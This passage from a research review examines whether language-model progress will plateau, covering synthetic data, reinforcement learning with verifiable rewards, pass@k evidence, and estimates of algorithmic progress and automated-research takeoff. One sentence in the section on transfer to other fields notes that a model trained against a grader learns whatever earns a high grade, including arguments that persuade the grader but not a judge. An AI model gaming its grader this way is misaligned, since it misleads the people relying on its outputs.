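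One of Stanford HAI's examples is SynthLLM, a method for turning pretraining documents into large synthetic datasets. Stanford HAI says that models trained entirely on this synthetic data achieve strong results but lag behind the leading systems on major benchmarks. The leading systems are also far larger, so the comparison is weak evidence about the data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) explains that the method starts from the existing pretraining corpus, so the synthetic data still depends on human writing. The paper applies the method only to mathematical reasoning, where answers are unusually easy to check.

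These experiments support the third step of the plateau argument, that substitutes are worse than fresh human text. Even in Yang's results from March 2026, the better of the two models got only 58% of the benefit of more human text. But the data premise also requires that substitutes be too poor to keep progress going, and they could keep it going without fully replacing human text. A developer who can stretch a dataset to twice its effective size, and its most valuable documents much further, still has some room for progress after using up the text on the web. How much is uncertain, because the controlled experiments that pretrain models from scratch on synthetic text stop at 6 billion parameters, and the companies with the largest models don't disclose how much of their training text is machine-written.

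## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains a model on its own output, but it checks every attempt automatically. If this training can teach new abilities, developers need much less human text to keep making progress, but if it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the pretraining data still limits what the model can do.

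### How the training works

The model writes several attempts at a problem, usually 8 or 16, and a program gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0. The training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed ones. The process repeats with the next problems.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO sets the size of each adjustment by comparing an attempt's score with the others on the same problem:

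$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Under this algorithm, a model can only learn from problems it already solves some of the time.

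Reinforcement learning can produce a lot of training data from a small set of problems, because the model writes new attempts on every pass. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch, for a total of about 1.2 million attempts. The scarce inputs are problems of suitable difficulty and reliable ways to check the answers. Human text matters indirectly, because the model needs pretraining before any of its attempts succeed.

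Reinforcement learning also makes test-time compute more useful. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, which may be too little for a hard problem. When the model writes out intermediate results, it does more calculation in total, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. It can also find a mistake and try something else. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole chain of reasoning when the answer is right, so habits that help long chains reach the right answer become more common.

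In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord illustrates this with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from 3.6. On a mathematics test, the reasoning model did only slightly better than 3.6 when both used the same number of tokens. But it could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and most of its improvement came from the extra length.

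### The sceptical hypothesis and pass@k

Sceptics think that reinforcement learning only helps a pretrained model find more often what it could already find, an effect known as sharpening. To test this, researchers compare the model before and after training and give both many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

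$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems and the pretrained model solves each of them 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%. The pretrained model overtakes the trained one at 35 attempts per problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar two-problem example to explain real experiments, in which training seems to push success rates towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others.

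### Evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the debate. It compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, depending on the test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

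The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models had not. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the starting models' success, since a mathematics answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. To check, Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs that pass a full set of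 tests are much harder to produce by luck.

Some of their own figures are less favourable to the sceptical hypothesis. They compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, all six left the model with a slightly higher pass@256 than before. On another test, made up of olympiad-level problems, the result depended on how long they trained with GRPO:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
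|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when pass@1 improved little. The experiment therefore shows that long training on a narrow set of problems reduces the variety of a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't add new abilities.

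Yue and colleagues also tested distillation. A Qwen model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k can detect new abilities. But the strongest model has no better model to learn from, which is also a limit of training on synthetic text.

### Longer training and harder tasks

The best-known contrary result is ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL trained a model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but it rivaled larger models on some tests and found solution strategies beyond those of its starting model. Liu's team used several techniques to keep the training stable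 and the output varied. The model found these new strategies after longer training, which suggests that the decline Yue's team measured isn't inevitable.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to ordinary training being spent mostly on problems the model can already solve some of the time. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't improve this score, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which lowers its score on other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised the average pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

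They then tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it may succeed the next time without having learned anything.

The result of a second experiment is harder to explain by chance. Chen's team trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm can still use such problems, because it lowers the probability of the failed attempts. The model may therefore have improved by avoiding its usual mistakes, without learning any new method. The gains were also small in most cases. A refined version of the technique raised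 pass@256 from 80.9% to 81.1% on Minerva and left it at 78.5% on another test. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more of the test's 30 problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers pass@1024 depends on the task. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as in Yue's study. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Liu's team had also seen the largest gains on tasks where the starting model did badly.

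This is about as close as these studies come to a test on unfamiliar tasks. Alibaba and Google haven't published the pretraining data for the two models, so outside researchers can't check whether it contained similar puzzles.

Cheng's team also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training. They collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions at each stage and had a language model sort them by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that did not appear among the 16 earlier solutions to the same question. On one programming problem, the starting model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used binary search, which is much faster, in 11 of 16 attempts.

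Even that method may not be new to the model. If the starting model used it 2% of the time, there would be a 72% chance that none of 16 attempts used it. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model picks each method can raise or lower pass@k, even if the model learns no new methods. But their proof assumes a fixed list of methods, so it can't show that real models never find new ones.

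In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. To look for signs of new understanding, they planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, which suggests the model had not become better at representing errors.

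Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge, which is clearly right for most of the problems, since its pass@256 was 94.5% before training. But sharpening alone wouldn't be expected to raise pass@256. The training run also added only 3.3 points to pass@1, which makes it a weak test of what reinforcement learning can do.

### Is pass@k a fair measure of ability?

A high pass@k is good evidence that a model can reach a solution, provided it didn't just guess the answer. Guessing is hard to rule out when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Guessing also favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution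 if *k* were astronomically large, although they used values of 1,024 or less.

Pass@k also counts a correct answer even when nobody could tell it from the wrong ones. One correct attempt among 256 is useful when software can check the results, but a patient who asks for a diagnosis can't use a correct answer mixed in with 255 wrong ones.

The most serious problem is that small gains in accuracy per step compound over long tasks, as the scaling results suggested. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. It can now do a task that it would almost never have completed in 1,024 attempts before training, even though it has learned no new step.

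Real systems seem to have improved in this way. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that scaling up reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute. Its examples include many of the long software tasks that the organisation METR uses to measure how long a task AI systems can complete.

A fall in pass@k at large *k* therefore shows that the model's answers have become less varied, and it is evidence against the claim that the trained model can solve a wider range of problems on that test. It doesn't show that the pretraining data limits what the model can do on longer tasks, so the sceptical hypothesis could be right about single steps but wrong about whole projects.

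### How the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of what happens as reinforcement learning uses more computation, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured the average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held back from training, and fitted this curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the success rate at which the curve levels off. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computation.

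For the team's best recipe, *B* was about 2. With that value, a developer gets half of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that computation, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase adds less than 1% of the possible gain.

The curve predicted results well. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fitted to the first half of that run closely matched the second half.

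This is a plateau only for one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer chains of reasoning also raised it. A larger model reached a much higher level and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any such curve must eventually flatten, and harder problems would start a new curve.

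The study is therefore evidence of a slowdown within a given set-up, but not of a qualitative ceiling. However, the larger model's advantage suggests that the results of reinforcement learning still depend heavily on the model it starts from.

### How much the model learns from each attempt

Ord expects a more general slowdown. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information a model gets from each kind of training. A token of ordinary text provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict much of the text. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is three million times less.

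An attempt provides at most one bit on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2%, as in the two-problem example, the average is 0.14 bits.

Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is worth more than other information. A check that gives partial credit could also provide more than one bit. He still expects the difference to matter, mainly because it will make progress narrower. Pretraining on the whole web improved thousands of skills that nobody had specifically targeted, whereas reinforcement learning improves the skills developers choose to train.

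Ord's later essay uses OpenAI's published charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, improved on AIME problems. From the slopes, Ord concluded that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from 100 times as much test-time compute. The early increases added little to the total computation used in training because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of it. By the time of Grok 4, xAI was apparently using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning means 5.5 times as much computation for the whole training run. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cost became prohibitive.

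The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, as Epoch AI argues in its reply. The figure depends on a few points from one company's charts, mostly for one kind of test. Better training methods also change the slope. In a comparable test, performance improved more than twice as fast with Khatri's best recipe as with GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's models.

The shortage of information doesn't fully explain the slope either. If every attempt provided 10,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining, a developer would need 10,000 times the computation at every point, but each further doubling would help as much as before. Doublings help less only if the information per unit of computation keeps falling. Longer attempts do reduce it, but it is unclear whether they reduce it enough to explain the slope.

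Epoch AI also disputes how long the cost of test-time compute will matter. It roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Falling prices help users of existing abilities more than they help developers reach new ones, which are expensive when they first appear.

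Another reply, from the openly speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), is that most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any given task, while the single bit from checking the model's attempt is entirely about success. That would explain why a few hundred reinforcement learning steps, or sometimes only ten, can greatly improve a model's performance on a task.

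Cheng's experiment shows how little information reinforcement learning may need. The team trained on about 1.6 million attempts, which can have provided at most one bit each, or 200 kilobytes in total. Qwen3's pretraining data provided tens of millions of times more, assuming 3 bits for each of its 36 trillion tokens. 200 kilobytes could hardly teach a model mathematics, but it is plenty for choosing between methods the model already has.

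The essay similarly concludes that reinforcement learning works when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, and that it can't teach something like a language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict examples of the kind of work that reinforcement learning will later improve. Because mid-training needs these examples, a shortage of data can still limit progress through reinforcement learning.

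### Do the gains carry over to other fields?

The lack of automatic checks outside mathematics and code would matter less if training on mathematics made a model better at reasoning in general.

Cheng and colleagues tested their models on mathematics, programming, knowledge and planning, and general capabilities. Training on mathematics always improved the models' mathematics, but results in the other areas were mixed. On many tests, the same training problems made one model better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not improve its results in every area.

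Their theory gives a reason. For a new problem $x'$, it predicts that the probability of choosing method *z* changes like this:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

The fraction is how much more often the model now uses the method on training problem $x_i$, and $c_i$ measures how similar that problem looks to the new one from the model's perspective. If training made the model use a method more often, the model also uses it more often on new problems that look similar to it. This helps when the method works on the new problem and hurts when the problem needs a different one. The formula also multiplies by the old probability, so a method that the model never used stays unused, while one that it used once in a thousand attempts can become its first choice.

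Reinforcement learning still carried over better than imitation in most of their tests. When they trained the same models to copy worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on many of them. Imitation teaches only the methods in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any method that works. The exceptions included a difficult science test, on which the Qwen model trained by imitation did best.

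None of the four categories covers legal work, writing quality or professional judgement, so the results allow only an indirect inference about those fields. If the same training can improve one model's programming and worsen another's, developers can't count on it to improve legal advice.

Developers could instead try to make such work checkable. An expert can write questions with definite answers, or a second model can grade the attempts. Khatri and colleagues list such graders as future work. But a model trained this way learns whatever earns a high grade, including arguments that would persuade the grader but not a judge. In these fields, developers could run short of reliable grading long before they run short of text.

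## Statistical studies of where past progress came from

The methods premise is partly a historical claim that language models improved because developers used more computation and refined what they already had, without fundamentally new methods. Several teams have tried to estimate how much of this improvement came from computation, methods and data. Their estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of ten or more, and they also disagree about what the improvement consisted of.

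### Measuring a method by the computation it saves

If an old method needs 3×10²¹ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²¹, the gain is threefold. More generally, if the old method needs *C* operations and the new one needs *C*/*f* to reach the same loss, the gain is *f*, and algorithmic progress is the growth of *f* over time.

This measure treats one new idea and thirty small adjustments alike if they save the same amount of computation. It also counts savings from better data as algorithmic progress. For example, a developer who filters spam out of the training data reaches the same performance with less computation, even if the algorithm is ten years old.

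Researchers usually estimate *f* from models that companies have already released. They either choose a level of performance and see how much less computation newer models need to reach it, or fit a formula that links performance to computation and release date. Both methods lack data, because many developers keep their training computation secret and most tests become too easy within a few years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives an example of an absurd estimate based on only two models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

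### Estimates of the yearly gain

The usual estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper analysed more than 200 results on two standard collections of text and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Growth in computation contributed even more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

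*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced loss with a single scale that combines many tests, which allowed it to compare models that had never taken the same test. Its main estimate of algorithmic progress was 6× a year, and two other methods gave 10× and 20×. The highest figures are for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to match a result already achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16× and an overall expectation of about 20×, both well below the 60× in its title.

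| Estimate | Performance measured by | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on two collections of text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | A scale combining many tests | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | General judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier test scores | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The 2024 range is wider than the original one because it includes later data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures close to three times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four, and a study of open-model prices found about three. The agreement is limited confirmation, because one of the three figures is a guess and the other two measure different things.

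Some of the disagreement is about whether to count catch-up progress. Catching up is easier than extending the frontier because a follower can train on the leader's output. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation, but the teacher had to be trained first. If the best models stopped improving, catch-up progress could continue for years, so even a rate of 60 would be poor evidence against a plateau.

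Test scores can also rise faster than general ability when developers prepare their models for the tests. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted an estimate that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, though they thought it might be slightly high. But they thought the estimate overstated catch-up algorithmic progress.

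Results from the 2024 formula also depend on its assumption that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this is false, and that correcting it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, partly because simple comparisons support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the same training computation. This implies a gain of two to five times a year.

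### Removing the improvements one at a time

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce through controlled experiments the 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure they took from the 2024 study.

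Most of the experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a model, retrain it and measure how much more computation it needs. The team tested changes such as better optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters) and better ways of encoding each token's position in a passage. Most of these changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

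They also compared a modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of model transformers replaced after 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At small scale, the transformer with all its refinements was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for changes the team had not tested, including better data, the total was about 76, roughly 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

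The transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. In models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, it rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3×10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated the total gain as

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The first factor is the move from LSTMs to transformers, the second is the move from OpenAI's 2020 scaling recipe to Chinchilla's, and the third is everything else that was counted. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain.

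The factor of 3.7 is arguably not a separate advance. The team assumed the best balance between parameters and text for the LSTM but the wasteful 2020 balance for the early transformer, and Chinchilla's recipe only removed that waste. If both designs use the best balance from the start, the change in architecture alone accounts for a factor of about 1,300, which is the whole 88%.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI quotes, put the gain at over 20,000 at 10²³ operations, while the growth rate in the revised version implies roughly 7,000. The transformer and the recipe change still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. But researchers have spent years learning to tune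 large transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might improve the LSTM.

They may also have explained less of the historical gain than they suggest. They report a remaining gap of 6.5 times between the 3,360-fold gain they explain and a historical gain of 22,000-fold. But at 2.83 times a year, a 22,000-fold gain takes under ten years, and the eleven years in their own calculation would give about 93,000-fold. The gap would then be about 28 times, so better data and untested small improvements could account for more of the gain.

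### If nothing like the transformer comes again

The efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year because developers train larger transformers, even without any new inventions. Training computation for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows roughly as computation to the power of 0.35. A transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, has a constant efficiency advantage of about twofold over an ordinary transformer.

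Estimates of algorithmic progress could therefore stay high long after researchers stopped finding better methods, and they would fall if computation stopped growing, even if researchers were as inventive as before. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy or chips could also slow algorithmic progress.

Without another change like the transformer, only the refinements would remain, and by their figures these gained 2.6 times over eleven years, or only about 9% a year. That low rate may also describe the years from 2018 to 2023, when progress was fast. If the team is right, developers improved on the first transformers in that period mainly by scaling them up. The lack of a new architecture would therefore slow progress only if computation or data also stopped growing, so the methods premise depends on the data premise.

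The history also counts against the strict form of the methods premise, since a change that makes every further unit of computation more valuable is a good candidate for a change in kind. Predicting another such change is mostly guesswork, because a single example is far too little to establish how often they occur. If they arrived at random and averaged one every eleven years, there would be a 63% chance of none in the next five years.

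A new architecture of this sort may also be hard to recognise, because it could perform only slightly better, or even worse, in the small-scale experiments that researchers use to choose between ideas. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. He also cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

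### Better data

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from training data. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, he says, but performs much better. Llama 2 learned from mostly random web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models.

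Millidge compares this to preparing a child for one exam from birth. On the exam, the child will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen a classroom, but will do worse at the things the other child grew up doing. He suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, a subject nobody tests.

He presents the argument as based on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same computation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of that kind from September 2026. It paired each of seven model recipes with each of seven public datasets, using one recipe and one dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. Because loss isn't comparable between datasets, the team scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

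With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one had the same effect as multiplying the computation by 12, and switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of the open model OLMo-2 had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The team describes the gains as mostly independent, since a model effect and a data effect added together explain 88% of the variation in scores. The gains look less independent when measured in computation. Upgrading both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times gives 44. Multiplying separate gains also overstates the total in the ablations.

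The experiment used about 50 million times less computation than Grok 4, and the team gives two reasons why data might matter less in larger models. A large model has enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text, and heavy filtering would leave so little text that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times. Many design improvements also made large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or saving memory, and small models get almost none of that benefit.

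Which dataset is better also depends on the test. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, whose pages came from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Patents are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions, though they might help a lot with patent law.

Gundlach's results conflict with Millidge's less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text, where a dataset that resembles exam questions brings little advantage. They also cite a study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Data should get more weight in explaining why test scores rose than in explaining why loss fell.

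If Millidge is right, the two premises of the plateau argument are linked, because past algorithmic progress used up part of the finite stock of training data. Most of the datasets in the podcast's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, and each better selection leaves less to gain from the next. Synthetic data and expert-made examples might replace that stock, but the experiment tested neither. Millidge became slightly more pessimistic about timelines because he thinks a system that needs experts to demonstrate every skill still lacks the core of learning.

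### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the link between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models. She attributes the trend to techniques that add little training computation, such as distillation, training on instructions, and chains of reasoning.

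The pairs show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7×10²³ operations. Chinchilla, with nearly nine times the parameters, took about 6×10²³. Some of the progress that seems to have come without more scale came from training on more text instead of adding parameters, which makes the supply of text more important.

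Frontier models also shrank for a time. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters. The decline did not last everywhere. Stanford HAI lists Grok 4, a later model, at 3 trillion.

Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, as its example of a small model catching up with Grok 4. But on the institute's AIME chart, Olmo 3 makes three times as many mistakes as Grok 4. The chart may not be fully reliable, because it shows Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from early 2024, with the top score, which is probably a labelling error.

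The chapter's summary also credits Olmo's results to pruning, deduplication and curation "alone". But Olmo 3.1 Think is a reasoning model, and the same chapter describes separate training stages, so careful text selection can't be the only cause. The example shows that a small model can score close to a much larger one on a mathematics test, but it doesn't show how much of that came from data.

### Were reasoning models a change in kind?

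Millidge calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the main real algorithmic improvement of recent years. Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training computation. Epoch AI includes this estimate in its list. At the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress, three times a year, the same gain would take about two years, though reasoning models cost more to run.

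Whether a gain was a change in kind depends on the criterion, and its size alone isn't enough to decide. The move from LSTMs to transformers is a useful comparison.

| Criterion for a change in kind | LSTM to transformer | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| A new network architecture | Yes | No |
| A new source of training signal | No | Yes, automatic checks of the model's own attempts |
| A new quantity that developers can scale up | No | Yes, computation while answering |
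| A greater return on each increase in training computation | Yes, in small experiments | Unknown |

LeCun, who cares about architecture, can fairly say that nothing fundamental has changed since 2017, but the source of the training signal last changed fundamentally with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The criterion that seems most relevant to a plateau is whether a change affects how much further scaling will help, and it has the least evidence. A tenfold gain measured at one scale could stay the same at larger scales or grow.

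Whether or not reasoning models were a change in kind, they give the plateau argument little support. If they were, methods were still changing in kind during the years when critics said they had stopped. If they were not, refining existing methods can still produce a roughly tenfold gain, so the methods premise can be true without implying that progress is about to slow. A defender of the argument could reply that reasoning training produced a one-time gain that developers already have. That is possible, but it is a prediction about the next method, and past gains can't confirm it.

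### Whether AI systems could find the missing methods

Another reply to the methods premise is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves. Ho describes the standard model of this, in which doubling the total research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^*r*. Better software lets a company run more or smarter automated researchers on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency brings the next one sooner and progress accelerates without new hardware, while if *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

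Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and they assume that software improves threefold a year. Ho now thinks tenfold is closer, and he says this would raise *r* several-fold. Under the definition above, *r* should only about double, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain.

Scale-dependent gains, by contrast, could make estimates of *r* too high. If efficiency rose mainly because developers trained larger transformers, these estimates attribute progress to research that actually came from computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithms alone could produce a takeoff if total computation stayed constant. On Gundlach's figures, most of the historical gain would not have happened under that condition. Ho considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, but he gives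 about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

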